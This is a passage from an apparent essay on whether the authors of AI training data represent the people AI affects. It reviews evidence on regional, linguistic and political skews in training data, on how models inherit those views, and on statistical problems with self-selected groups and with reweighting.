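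Pages from Asia did worst of any region. One English filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Subject matter explains part of this, because 29% of the East Asian sites fell into a single low-scoring topic about equipment and production. But Asian pages had the lowest scores on all four English filters even after the team adjusted for topic and length.

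The team found two reasons. Some filters misclassify English text as another language when it contains many foreign names, and some pages do mix languages. A counsellor in Lahore might write about interfaith marriages in English and repeat each paragraph in Urdu for local readers. A filter designed for pages in one language could discard both versions.

Filtering seems to change the regional make-up of a corpus rather little. Gopher's rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern America. East Asian sites were under 4% of the sites with a known country before filtering, so the difference in removal rates would lower their share by about 0.2 percentage points. The gap between Nigeria and New Zealand existed before any filtering. Filtering can change the mix of professions much more, since a developer that kept only the top tenth of pages could more than triple the share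 that software engineers wrote.

These estimates come from testing each filter alone, but developers run several in a row, so the combined effect may be larger. The removal rates from 2024 also may not hold for newer versions of the language detectors. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluates the leading detectors on web data.

Filtering can also differ between languages. *Apertus* kept only the highest-quality 10% or 33% of documents in 20 large languages, including Danish, and took a random sample in every other language, so Korean documents didn't have to pass a quality test at that stage. Random sampling roughly preserves the mix of authors, though it can't add people who never published.

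### Who builds the datasets

Developers also train on datasets assembled for the purpose, such as collections of questions and answers for post-training. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) traced 3,916 public datasets to the 659 organisations that released them. The text in their audit is post-training data. North American and European organisations accounted for 93% of its tokens and about 60% of the hours of speech and video. African and South American organisations accounted for less than 0.2% in each medium.

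Longpre and colleagues also calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of concentration that is 0 if every country supplies the same amount and close to 1 if one country supplies nearly everything. It was 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video. More countries contributed each year, but none of the three figures had changed significantly since 2013, because the leading countries kept adding data too.

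This is strong evidence about who assembles training data but weak evidence about who wrote it. For example, Asian organisations account for 39% of the speech hours, mostly because of one collection, YODAS, whose recordings come from YouTube. The people in the recordings could live anywhere. Similarly, if a university in California released a dataset of essays by Kenyan students, the audit would count it as American.

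### Code and images

Code has one obvious skew, because everyone who writes it can program and most people can't. Other skews are harder to establish. *AboutMe* includes 365,000 personal sites that name a job in computing or mathematics, which shows that programmers publish a lot of prose but not who writes the code.

Counting accounts on GitHub, where programmers share their work, would give a better idea of who can contribute code than of who does. A student who never posted anything counts the same as someone whose library runs in thousands of products. Much professional code never reaches a public corpus because an employer owns it and keeps it private. An AI developer may then keep only popular projects, or only those with a permissive licence. All of this affects whose code ends up in the training data, and a headcount of programmers would miss it.

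An image on the web can have several contributors, including the person who took or drew it, the person who posted it, and the person who wrote the caption from which a model learns what it shows. For example, a hotel may post a professional photographer's wedding picture on its website with a caption by its marketing agency. To measure whether image contributors are representative, researchers would first have to decide which of these people to count.

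The roles in *AboutMe* include about 312,000 mentions of artists and 188,000 of photographers, which suggests that people who make images for a living are common among individuals with English websites. Gopher's filtering rules removed about 35% of pages on photography and art, but a rule about word counts wouldn't necessarily apply to an image dataset.

Image datasets are also filtered. Lucy and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hong and colleagues of a filter that scores how well each caption matches its picture. The filter excluded data from LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates than data from others.

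Longpre and colleagues did not audit images. The closest medium they covered was video, where 71% of the data came from YouTube, so most of it comes from people who upload to a single American platform.

| Medium | Skew | Size | Date | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Towards English | 49.6% of websites | February 2026 | Fair. W3Techs counts sites, not amounts of text |
| Text | Away from Africa | African endings on 0.61% of pages | 2026 | Fair. Common Crawl can't place the 45% of pages on .com and .net |
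| Text | Towards the US and UK | About 58% of English sites with a known country | 2020–2023 | Good for the sites Lucy and colleagues sampled, which all have an "about" page |
| Text | Towards arts and media work | 1.1 million of 2.0 million personal sites that state a role | 2020–2023 | Fair. People choose which roles to mention |
| Text | Towards men | 71% of Reddit users | 2016 | Poor. Gururangan and colleagues cite it for one site, long ago |
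| Code | Towards people who can program | All authors | Any | Certain by definition, but it implies nothing definite about country or gender |
| Images | Against LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men | Higher removal rates under one type of filter | 2024 | Limited. Lucy and colleagues report it second-hand, and it concerns filtering only |
| Video, as the nearest measure for images | Towards North American and European dataset makers | 60% of hours | To 2024 | Good on who built the datasets in the audit by Longpre and colleagues, silent on who filmed |

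Premise 1 is well supported for the language and country of people who write text. It is plausible for their profession, although the best figures cover only people with their own websites. For gender, and for people who write code or make images, the evidence in the table shows the direction of the skew more clearly than its size. Opponents of contributor voice would be claiming too much if they relied on an exact degree of skew, but their objection requires only that contributors differ noticeably from affected people. Contributors surely do, since they include more New Zealanders than Nigerians.

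### Closed datasets, licences and synthetic text

All of these figures describe public data. Lucy and colleagues noted in 2024 that prominent commercial models often lacked the documentation needed for a study like theirs. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that private datasets might fill some of the gaps they found in public ones. A frontier developer could have bought large archives in Gujarati or discarded nearly everything except English textbooks and code.

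To find out who wrote a current frontier model's training data, an outsider would need the developer's list of sources, a description of its filters, and the number of times it trained the model on each source. Repeats give some authors more weight than their share of the stored text suggests.

Licensing may also change the mix of authors. Longpre and colleagues found that 99.8% of the text in their audit came at least partly from a source with some limit on commercial use, often because a company's model had generated the text and the company's terms forbid using it to build a competitor. A developer that respected every such limit would have to use text by different authors. Reddit and Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, have also tightened their terms in recent years. If developers pay for access, platforms and publishers that own large archives will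 make deals more easily than bloggers will.

A project that commits to licensed text can also choose its languages deliberately. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a collection of training data that prioritizes Dutch. Part of it comes from web pages with a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse a work on stated conditions. The team kept eight languages, including Afrikaans and West Frisian, which few developers would include. English still contributed 87.5 billion tokens to that part.

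The same project's licence rules can exclude an entire group of authors. Wikipedia's licence requires people who adapt its articles to share the result on the same terms, which conflicts with the project's rules on commercial use. A corpus that follows such rules strictly would lose the work of Wikipedia's editors, who are among the people with the clearest claim to have built the commons.

Some training text is synthetic, meaning that a model generated it, so nobody wrote it in the ordinary sense. In the public post-training datasets that Longpre and colleagues traced, the amount of synthetic text rose from less than 0.1% of the amount of encyclopedia text in 2020 to 10% by 2024, making it the fifth-largest source. OpenAI's models had generated much of it. If those models reproduced patterns from the human writing they were trained on, the synthetic text could, without naming any author,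 pass the original skew to the next model.

Developers could instead use synthetic text to fill gaps, for instance by generating more pages in languages that have few. This doesn't seem to have been usual up to 2024, since 23% of synthetic datasets included translation, compared with 72% of other text datasets. Generating Gujarati text, however good, would also improve the balance of languages without adding any Gujarati authors who could claim a vote as contributors.

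## How far authors' views show up in the data and in models

According to Premise 2, contributors also differ from affected people in their views on how AI should behave. Researchers could test this directly by asking a sample of authors and a sample of the public how a model should answer the mother's question, then comparing the replies. They have mostly studied the text instead, estimating which opinions it expresses and checking whether models express the same ones.

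### Left and right in the training data

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured political opinion in the training data of three open models. The revised version of the paper covers OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, which the team chose because their training data doesn't overlap, so a shared dataset couldn't explain a shared slant. Post-training data was available only for OLMo 3.

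The largest of the six datasets is four terabytes, far too much to classify in full. The team drew random samples of 200,000 to 500,000 documents from five of the datasets and used all of the smallest one. They excluded collections of code and mathematics and documents that weren't in English, which left about 1.4 million documents.

Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model gave a political label, the researchers used that label. If one label was left-leaning and the other right-leaning, they used Gemma's.

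| Dataset | Stage of training | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3's example answers | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3's preference data | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

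Most of the text has no political leaning, but every dataset contains more left-leaning than right-leaning text. The samples are large enough that sampling error is small. For example, the 95% confidence interval for Dolma 3's left-to-right ratio is 1.73 to 1.82.

Labelling errors matter more. Ceron and colleagues tested the classifier on 2,923 news articles that people had already rated, and it found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. It did better on 145 documents from the pretraining data, finding 89% of the right-leaning documents and 81% of the left-leaning ones. Because the classifier misses left-leaning text more often, the researchers think they may have underestimated the left-leaning share.

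Mislabeling neutral documents as political could distort the ratio in either direction. In the news test, 14% of neutral articles received a political label. The rate must be much lower on ordinary web pages, since only about 5% of all pretraining documents received such a label. The second test couldn't measure this rate because it contained no neutral documents. If even 1% of neutral documents were mislabeled, there would be nearly half as many false political labels as there are right-leaning documents in Dolma 3.

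As a check, the team also counted documents from well-known US news outlets, classing each outlet as left- or right-leaning by the ratings of its articles. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of these documents. But 74 of the 94 outlets on the list (79%) counted as left-leaning, so the check confirms the direction of the skew but mostly reflects the make-up of the list.

A ratio above one doesn't show that authors are unrepresentative. If a country had two left-leaning residents for every right-leaning one, a ratio of 2 would match its population. The classifier's instructions also define left and right in American terms, by sympathy with Democratic or Republican viewpoints and by phrases such as "death tax". An article defending public healthcare could count as left-leaning even in a country where the main conservative party supports it. On gay rights, the same scale might put the middle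 of world opinion well to the right. The ratios therefore can't show how far authors' views are from those of everyone a global chatbot affects, or in which direction.

### Do models follow the data?

To compare the data with the models, Ceron and colleagues used eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment, instead of left and right. They used GPT-5.4 mini to classify each document as supporting a policy, opposing it or taking no position. On 200 human-labelled documents, its average precision, roughly the share of its labels that were correct, was 78%. The team subtracted the number of opposing documents from the number supporting and divided by the total of the two to get a score between −1 and 1.

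The issue closest to the mother's question is what the paper calls a liberal society, which covers civil rights, gender equality and protection for minorities. In the Pile, 2,697 documents supported it and 887 opposed it, a score of 0.51. Documents on migration were much more evenly split, with 459 for restrictions and 533 against, a score of −0.07. An author chosen for a left-leaning document about gender equality might be no more likely than anyone else to favour open borders.

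The models answered 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as whether childcare should be free for at least three days a week. The team used six wordings of each statement, 12 sets of instructions and 30 repeats, giving 2,160 answers per statement. They scored the answers on each of eight issues from −1 to 1, as they had the datasets, then calculated how closely the models' scores correlated with the datasets' scores. The average correlation was 0.88 across seven pairings of a model with a dataset (the maximum is 1).

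That is a high figure, but each correlation is calculated from only eight points. Falcon2's is also 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. Pythia's was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many unusable answers. The other five pairings involve versions of OLMo 3. A correlation also doesn't measure how strong the opinions are, so a model with the same pattern of opinions but twice as extreme would still score 1.

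The four pretraining datasets also resemble each other, with an average correlation of 0.96, so Falcon2's opinions would probably match the Pile almost as well as they match its own training data. The study therefore can't connect a model to the particular people who wrote its data, and any other group with the same pattern of opinions would match the model just as well.

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, compared training data with the views of a known population, using a survey that had asked at least 1,500 Americans about each of 32 Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. They searched training datasets for documents on each case and had a language model score how strongly each document supported the court's decision. Then they asked eight models the survey's questions.

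Two versions of an earlier OLMo model correlated at 0.57 and 0.63 with Dolma, the dataset used to pretrain them. Most of the eight models showed no significant correlation with the American public, or with Democrats or Republicans separately. This is better evidence for premise 2 than a ratio, because it suggests that views in the text differ from the public's on specific questions. One exception was Llama 3 70B, which correlated at 0.53 with its presumed training data and 0.48 with Democrats, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

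Neither study shows that the data caused the models' views. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, tested for a causal effect by changing the data. They continued pretraining Llama 2, whose training data included little Chinese text, on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted. After 6,400 articles, the retrained model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, as did random Chinese web pages.

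The effect persisted after ordinary English post-training, which the researchers applied to every version before testing it. A model already trained on billions of Chinese pages would presumably be harder to influence. Still, the experiment shows that opinions in pretraining text can influence a model's answers, which the correlations only suggest.

### What developers add

The most lopsided datasets in the table are the two for post-training, which developers choose. The share of left-leaning text is about 40% lower in OLMo 3's example answers than in Dolma 3, and the share of right-leaning text is more than 80% lower. The positions in the example answers are also significantly stronger than those in the pretraining data on five of the eight issues. If someone finds the finished model too progressive, much of the responsibility lies with the developer rather than with the bloggers and novelists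 who wrote pretraining text.

But OLMo 3's opinions already leaned the same way before post-training, when they had a correlation of 0.92 with those in Dolma 3. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found something similar in reward models, which estimate the answers that raters would prefer. They had ten of these models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama, score single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is.

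Reward models built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", while those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success". The difference remained when the reward models were trained on the same human ratings, and the team traced it back to the pretrained models. Developers who hired the same raters but started from different models might therefore end up with chatbots that differ in how much weight they give to the daughter's freedom and the family's bonds. But one-word answers are very different from advice about a marriage, and the team didn't identify which training texts caused the difference.

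Raters can also choose only among the answers a model gives them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that a model's default answers tend to be so alike that developers struggle to learn what different people would prefer. If every draft reply to the mother stressed the daughter's choice, no rater could reward one that explained the family's tradition.

Within post-training, the example answers seem to matter most. *Value Drifts* (2025), a study of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, found that training on example answers generally sets a model's values and that later training on preferences rarely changes them much. But Xu and colleagues found no significant link between models' opinions on the court cases and their post-training data. The evidence doesn't let us divide responsibility neatly between authors and developers, and the split probably varies by topic.

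### Whose opinions models resemble

Other studies compare models directly with people instead of examining the training data. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared them using questionnaires from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and Durmus and colleagues used the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about family, religion and politics. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a later comparison of five GPT models with national surveys. All five most resembled people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt brought the newer models closer to its people's views for 71% to 81% of countries, but didn't remove the Western default.

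Those models were all American, so the cause could have been American developers rather than the text. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested ten Chinese and ten American models in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*. The models answered 36 questions about moral values and 19 from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia are ever justifiable. The team compared their answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people.

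All 20 models answered more like the Americans. On the World Values Survey questions, this tendency was only about a tenth weaker in Chinese models. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, reduced the tendency only a little. This fits the idea that models pick up values from English-language text, whoever builds them, though Chinese developers may also have copied American methods or trained on American models' output.

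The 36 moral questions exaggerate how much closer the models' answers are to Americans' than to Chinese people's. On these questions, even the average Chinese answer was slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. Haslett and colleagues checked this and found a much larger gap for every model, so the questionnaire doesn't account for the whole difference.

In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) found that the developer matters more than this suggests. In late 2024 they asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, then had each model rate how positive its own description was. Models from Arab countries, China, Russia and the West favoured different kinds of people, and the language of the question also made a difference. American models also differed from one another over progressive values.

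The two results are compatible. A Chinese model could share American views on divorce and still describe critics of the Chinese government harshly, because its developer controls what it says about those critics far more closely than what it says about divorce. Buyl and colleagues also count the choice of training data as one way creators shape a model, so their result isn't evidence against the influence of text.

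The national comparisons show that the mother in Lahore is likely to get an answer closer to American opinion than to her neighbours', but not that American authors differ from Americans who publish nothing. If a model resembled the American public as a whole, that would, if anything, suggest that the two groups agree.

### Documents are not authors

All the studies of training data count documents, whereas contributor voice would give votes to people. Counting documents and counting people can produce opposite majorities. Suppose 60 right-leaning authors write one post each and 40 left-leaning authors write four each. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning posts is 160 to 60, or about 2.7, slightly above the Pile's, yet most of the authors voting would lean right.

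A document may not express its author's view. A novelist can give a domineering father the novel's best lines without agreeing with him, and a reporter can quote a cleric she dislikes. In OLMo 3's example answers, one common topic among the political documents has keywords such as "assistant", "harmful", "stereotypes" and "respectful". These look more like words from a chatbot's replies to offensive requests than from anyone's political writing.

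Copying further weakens the link between authors and the opinions in the data. Waight and colleagues found 3.1 million documents in a large Chinese-language training dataset that shared long passages with state-coordinated news. Only 12% came from known government or news sites. A count of contributors might credit the rest to whoever ran the pages where they appeared. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, 3% to 24% contained such passages, depending on the keyword.

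In smaller languages, an institution can supply much of the text under its own name. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a collection of 118 million state media articles, reports that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. A tally of opinions in that data would reflect what government editors chose to publish much more than what Uyghur speakers think.

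Political opinions are also an imperfect guide to views on AI. A progressive columnist might want the model to list considerations and decline to advise, because she distrusts technology companies more than tradition. A conservative priest might want the same, because he thinks families should take such questions to a person. Their documents would get opposite political labels, but they would vote the same way on the marriage rule.

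None of these researchers asked both the public and writers, artists or programmers the same questions about how an AI should behave, so Premise 2 lacks direct evidence. The indirect evidence makes the premise plausible for contested political and moral topics, but has almost no bearing on other topics, such as whether a model should flatter its users or admit uncertainty.

A direct test wouldn't be very hard for the part of the web where authors are identifiable. Researchers could draw documents at random from an open dataset, contact the people who wrote them, and ask how a model should answer the mother's question and a few dozen like it. They could ask a representative sample of the public in the same countries the same questions. They could then count the authors' answers with one vote per person and again with one vote per token, to see how much any difference from the public depends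 on the voting rule. Anonymous forum posters, who wrote much of the relevant text, would be hard to reach.

### Would a vote count contributors twice?

If authors' opinions reach models through the training data, someone could argue that authors already have more influence than anyone else, and that giving them a formal vote would count their opinions twice.

Suppose that 70% of authors, but only 45% of affected people, want the model to stress the daughter's choice. The model picks up that tendency from the text. If the authors then vote on whether to keep it, they approve it by a wide margin, even though most affected people would have voted against it. The vote is a poor check on the data because the same group supplied both.

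The reply is that unchosen influence isn't a say. People who have a say know what they are deciding, can choose a direction and can change their minds. The novelist whose book a developer scraped could do none of these things, and she can't withdraw her influence from a finished model. The domineering father in her book may even have made the model more deferential to parents, which is the opposite of what she wants. People also don't normally lose a vote because they have influenced others. A schoolteacher who shapes the opinions of hundreds of future voters still gets a vote.

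This reply refutes the claim that authors have already had their turn. It helps the mother much less, because the model's answer affects her whether or not anybody intended it. If a vote is meant to correct a slant in the data, the people who wrote the data are an odd group of voters to choose, even if none of them is to blame for the slant. A vote could let the novelist undo what the model learned from her villain, but only if enough other authors agreed with her.

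The reply also fails for institutions that publish in order to change opinion. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes an audit of GPT-5.5 in the languages of 38 countries. The less open a country's media, the more often answers in its language were more favorable to those in power than answers in English. Waight and colleagues think this influence has been unintentional so far, but warn that governments now have a reason to pursue it deliberately. A state news agency can decide what to publish, see how models respond and adjust. If votes were allocated by tokens, that agency would have deliberately gained both kinds of influence.

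## Measuring and correcting an unrepresentative group

A group can be unrepresentative only of a particular population. The programmers whose code trained a coding assistant may closely resemble its users but differ greatly from their own neighbours. Premise 1 compares contributors with affected people, but most of the figures that support it use other populations for comparison. For example, the number of Gujarati web pages looks tiny beside the number of living Gujarati speakers, and Xu and colleagues compared training data with the views of American adults.

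### Four populations to compare contributors with

When critics of contributor voice call contributors unrepresentative, they could be comparing them with internet users, users of AI models, affected people or everyone alive. If the family in the marriage example includes a grandmother who will live with the couple but has never been online, she is an affected person but not an internet user.

| Population | Size in 2026 | Who is missing |
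|---|---|---|
| Internet users | About 6.3 billion | The grandmother |
| Users of AI models | No more than about 6.3 billion | The grandmother, and the daughter, who never opens the app |
| Affected people | Depends on the decision | People whose lives the rule never touches |
| Everyone alive | About 8.3 billion | People not yet born |

The figures for internet users come from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026) reports the ITU's latest estimates, according to which 76% of the world's population is online and 2 billion people are offline. The offline share, 24%, is well below the 37% that Mihalcea and colleagues cited. Internet use ranges from 93% of people in high-income countries to 32% in low-income countries. The gap between men (79%) and women (74%) is much smaller.

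These figures are estimates, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) revises. ITU (2025) estimated that 6 billion people were online in 2025, and has since raised that to 6.1 billion.

Current figures for internet access also understate how many people had no chance to contribute, because training data includes text from years when far fewer people were online. According to ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo* (2026), the share of people online was 15% in 2005, passed a quarter in 2009 and passed half only in 2019. About three quarters of the people alive in 2009 therefore couldn't have joined a forum thread written that year.

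Using everyone alive as the comparison, instead of only internet users, makes little difference to the balance between men and women but a large difference to the balance between rich and poor countries. People in low-income countries are about a third as likely to be online as people in high-income ones, so including people who are offline nearly triples low-income countries' weight relative to high-income ones.

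Internet access explains only part of the skew among authors. In the sample of English websites that Lucy and colleagues studied, New Zealand had about a hundred times as many sites per person as Nigeria. People in the richest group of countries are about three times as likely to have internet access as people in the poorest, and the gap was probably somewhat wider when the sites were collected. So New Zealand would still be far ahead in sites per internet user, most likely by a factor of more than twenty.

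Users of AI models are harder to count than internet users. The number of people online is a rough upper limit, since most people need a connection to reach a chatbot. Developers can count accounts, but one person may have several and a family may share one. Each product's users may also be quite unlike the rest of the country.

Facebook shows how large that difference can be. In *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) used the company's advertising tools to estimate who its active users were in 2021. They made up 87% of American adults but 40% of Indian adults. Of the Indian users, 76% were men and 76% had a college education, compared with 52% and 13% of adults in the census. A chatbot's users in India may have a different profile, but if they had the same one, a developer that took its own users as the standard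 would give Indian women about half the weight their numbers justify.

The objection is about the people a model affects, and nobody can list them all in advance. The marriage rule affects families who ask about a marriage, including relatives who don't know that anyone asked. A rule about how a model screens job applications would affect different people. Researchers therefore have to use a population they can count. For a coding assistant, its users are a reasonable choice. For a general chatbot available in most countries, everyone alive seems the best of the three, because it leaves out hardly anyone the model affects, though it includes some people the model doesn't affect.

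### Why a huge group can still mislead

Having hundreds of millions of contributors averages out differences that arise by chance, but not those that arise because some people are more likely to contribute than others.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the gap between a group's average opinion and the average opinion of the population it comes from:

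error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population who contribute, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much opinions vary across the population. For a yes/no question, σ is largest, at 0.5, when people are evenly split. The correlation between contributing and holding the opinion, ρ, is zero if supporters and opponents of a rule are equally likely to contribute, and positive if supporters are more likely to.

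To derive the formula, let R be 1 for each person in the population who contributed and 0 for everyone else, and let G be 1 for each person who favours the rule and 0 for everyone else. The average of G among contributors minus its average in the whole population equals the covariance of R and G divided by f. The covariance is the correlation of R and G times their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so dividing by f gives the formula above. Because the derivation is only algebra, the formula holds for any group, however its members came to be in it, provided that they report their opinions truthfully.

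Suppose a tenth of the world's people, about 800 million, are contributors, the correlation is 0.05, and exactly half of humanity wants the model to stress the daughter's choice. The square root of 0.9/0.1 is 3, so the error is 0.05 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points. This means 57.5% of contributors would want the model to stress her choice.

A correlation of 0.05 sounds negligible, and it reflects a small difference in behaviour. In this example, 11.5% of the rule's supporters contribute, compared with 8.5% of its opponents. Nobody has excluded anyone, and 340 million contributors oppose the rule.

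A random sample of 44 people would typically miss the true figure by about the same 7.5 points, so in that sense 800 million contributors are as informative as 44 people drawn at random. But asking the contributors again would produce the same error, while averaging many random samples would bring the answer closer to the truth, because each sample would probably miss by a different amount and perhaps in a different direction.

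An analyst who mistook the contributors for a random sample would also be far too confident in the result, because the usual margin of error for 800 million respondents is less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

Random selection protects a sample by keeping the correlation close to zero. For a random sample from a population of 8 billion, the typical correlation is about 0.00001, roughly 4,500 times smaller than in the example. Meng compares this to tasting soup, where a spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the cook has stirred it well.

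When a group selects itself, its share of the population matters more than its size. In the next table, the correlation is still 0.05, and the population is assumed to be 8 billion people, evenly split.

| Share who contribute | Contributors | Contribution rate among supporters and opponents | Error | Equally accurate random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 1.5% and 0.5% | 24.9 points | 4 people |
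| 10% | 800 million | 11.5% and 8.5% | 7.5 points | 44 people |
| 50% | 4 billion | 52.5% and 47.5% | 2.5 points | 400 people |
| 90% | 7.2 billion | 91.5% and 88.5% | 0.8 points | 3,600 people |

In the first row, where only 1% of people contribute, a correlation of 0.05 means that supporters are three times as likely to contribute as opponents. This is a much stronger tendency than in the other rows, so it would be wrong to assume that the correlation stays the same whenever someone redefines "contributor".

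Broader definitions of a contributor do give smaller errors in the table, though. Vincent and colleagues want coalitions that include ordinary consumers. If everyone online counted as a contributor, the share would be 76%, and a correlation of 0.05 would produce an error of only 1.4 points. That group would be far more representative than authors are, mainly because it would include most people.

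Nobody can calculate the correlation from contributors' opinions alone, because it also depends on what everyone else thinks. The 0.05 is therefore an illustration, and the true correlation for authors and the marriage rule could be higher, lower or negative. After the votes in the 2016 US presidential election were counted, Meng calculated the correlation between answering a large pre-election survey and supporting Donald Trump. It was about −0.005, a tenth of the size assumed here. Even with a correlation that small, Meng found, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

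An error of this kind doesn't always change the outcome of a vote. If a tenth of people contribute and the correlation is 0.05, a rule that 30% of everyone supports would get 37% of contributors' votes and still lose, while a rule with 45% support would get 52% and wrongly win. A contributor vote would therefore get many lopsided questions right but could go wrong on close ones, where people most want a say. If there were three rules for answering the mother, the formula would apply separately to each rule's share of the vote, and overstating one share would mean understating the combined share of the other two.

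### A test with a known answer

Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination gave statisticians a rare chance to measure such errors, because governments were counting the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of American adults with the official count of people who had received at least one dose. Facebook invited its users to one survey, which drew about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau contacted people by text message and email for another, and received about 75,000 responses every two weeks. The third, by Axios and Ipsos, had only about 1,000 respondents each time. Ipsos had recruited its panel from randomly chosen postal addresses and gave internet access and tablets to members who lacked them.

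By mid-May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated the vaccination rate by 17 percentage points and the Census Bureau's survey by 14. The small survey was off by about 4 points. In April, a week of the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of ten people. The official count was also imperfect, but even if it was off by 5%, the Facebook survey would still be at least 14 points too high.

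The designers of the Facebook survey disputed what an earlier version of this analysis proved. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) argued that the survey was meant to detect changes and compare places, and that a steady bias does little harm to either. A survey that is always 10 points too high will still show a 5-point rise correctly. They found that by early May, the survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate had a correlation of about 0.8 with the official ranking, where 1 means the same order. By summer, a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states as well.

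They also objected that the formula attributes every error to who answered, when some people may have answered incorrectly. The same problem could affect contributors, since someone who knows that a vote will bind a developer may vote tactically.

Bradley and colleagues likewise found that the survey ranked the states much more accurately in May than in March. But its overestimate of the vaccination rate grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so it exaggerated how fast the rate was rising.

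Both sides' findings can help a developer decide what to ask contributors. It could reasonably consult contributors to learn which of fifty draft rules people find most divisive, or which objections it has overlooked. It would have much less justification for relying on their answers to determine whether a majority of affected people support one of those rules, because that depends on the overall level of support, which the large surveys got wrong.

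The Indian version of the Facebook survey had even larger errors. Yang and colleagues found that it overestimated vaccination by 37 percentage points on average, despite receiving about 25,000 responses a week. A typical week's responses estimated the vaccination rate about as accurately as a random sample of two people would.

Yang and colleagues also examined a telephone survey that did start from a random sample, of about 2,700 people a week. Its estimates were 14 points too high on average and about as accurate as a random sample of nine people, probably because those who agreed to answer differed from those who didn't. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* examined 34 surveys of vaccination in Germany and found that 29 differed significantly from the official rate among people aged 18 to 59. The median error was 9.8 points.

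A critic of contributor voice therefore shouldn't assume that an ordinary opinion poll would show what affected people want. The 44 random people in the worked example are an ideal case because they all agree to take part. A real poll may have a much smaller correlation than a group of volunteers, but it won't be zero.

### What reweighting can fix

The standard way to correct an unrepresentative group is to reweight it, counting members of under-represented groups more heavily so that the totals match a target population. Many surveys do this, and a contributor vote could too.

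Suppose people in rich countries make up 80% of contributors but only 20% of the world's population.

| | Group A | Group B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of contributors | 80% | 20% | |
| Share of population | 20% | 80% | |
| Support for the rule among contributors | 70% | 40% | 64% before reweighting, 46% after |
| Support for the rule in the whole group | 65% | 25% | 33% |

Suppose group A makes up 80% of contributors but only 20% of the population, and group B makes up the rest. A proposed rule is supported by 70% of contributors in A and 40% of those in B. If every contributor counts equally, total support is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%, a majority. To reweight the votes, an organiser divides each group's share of the population by its share of contributors. Each contributor in A then counts as a quarter of a vote and each contributor in B as four votes, so one contributor in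 B has as much weight as sixteen in A. Support falls to 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%, which is no longer a majority.

Reweighting reversed the result, correctly in this case. But true support is 0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 25% = 33%, so the reweighted figure is still 13 points too high. If the threshold for adopting the rule were 40%, the organiser would adopt it by mistake.

The remaining error arises because reweighting assumes that contributors in each group think like the rest of their group. This is nearly true in A, and the 5-point difference there adds only 1 point to the total because A is a fifth of the population. In B, contributors are 15 points more favourable than the group as a whole, which adds the other 12 points. Reweighting relies most on contributors from underrepresented groups, who are few and probably the least typical of their groups.

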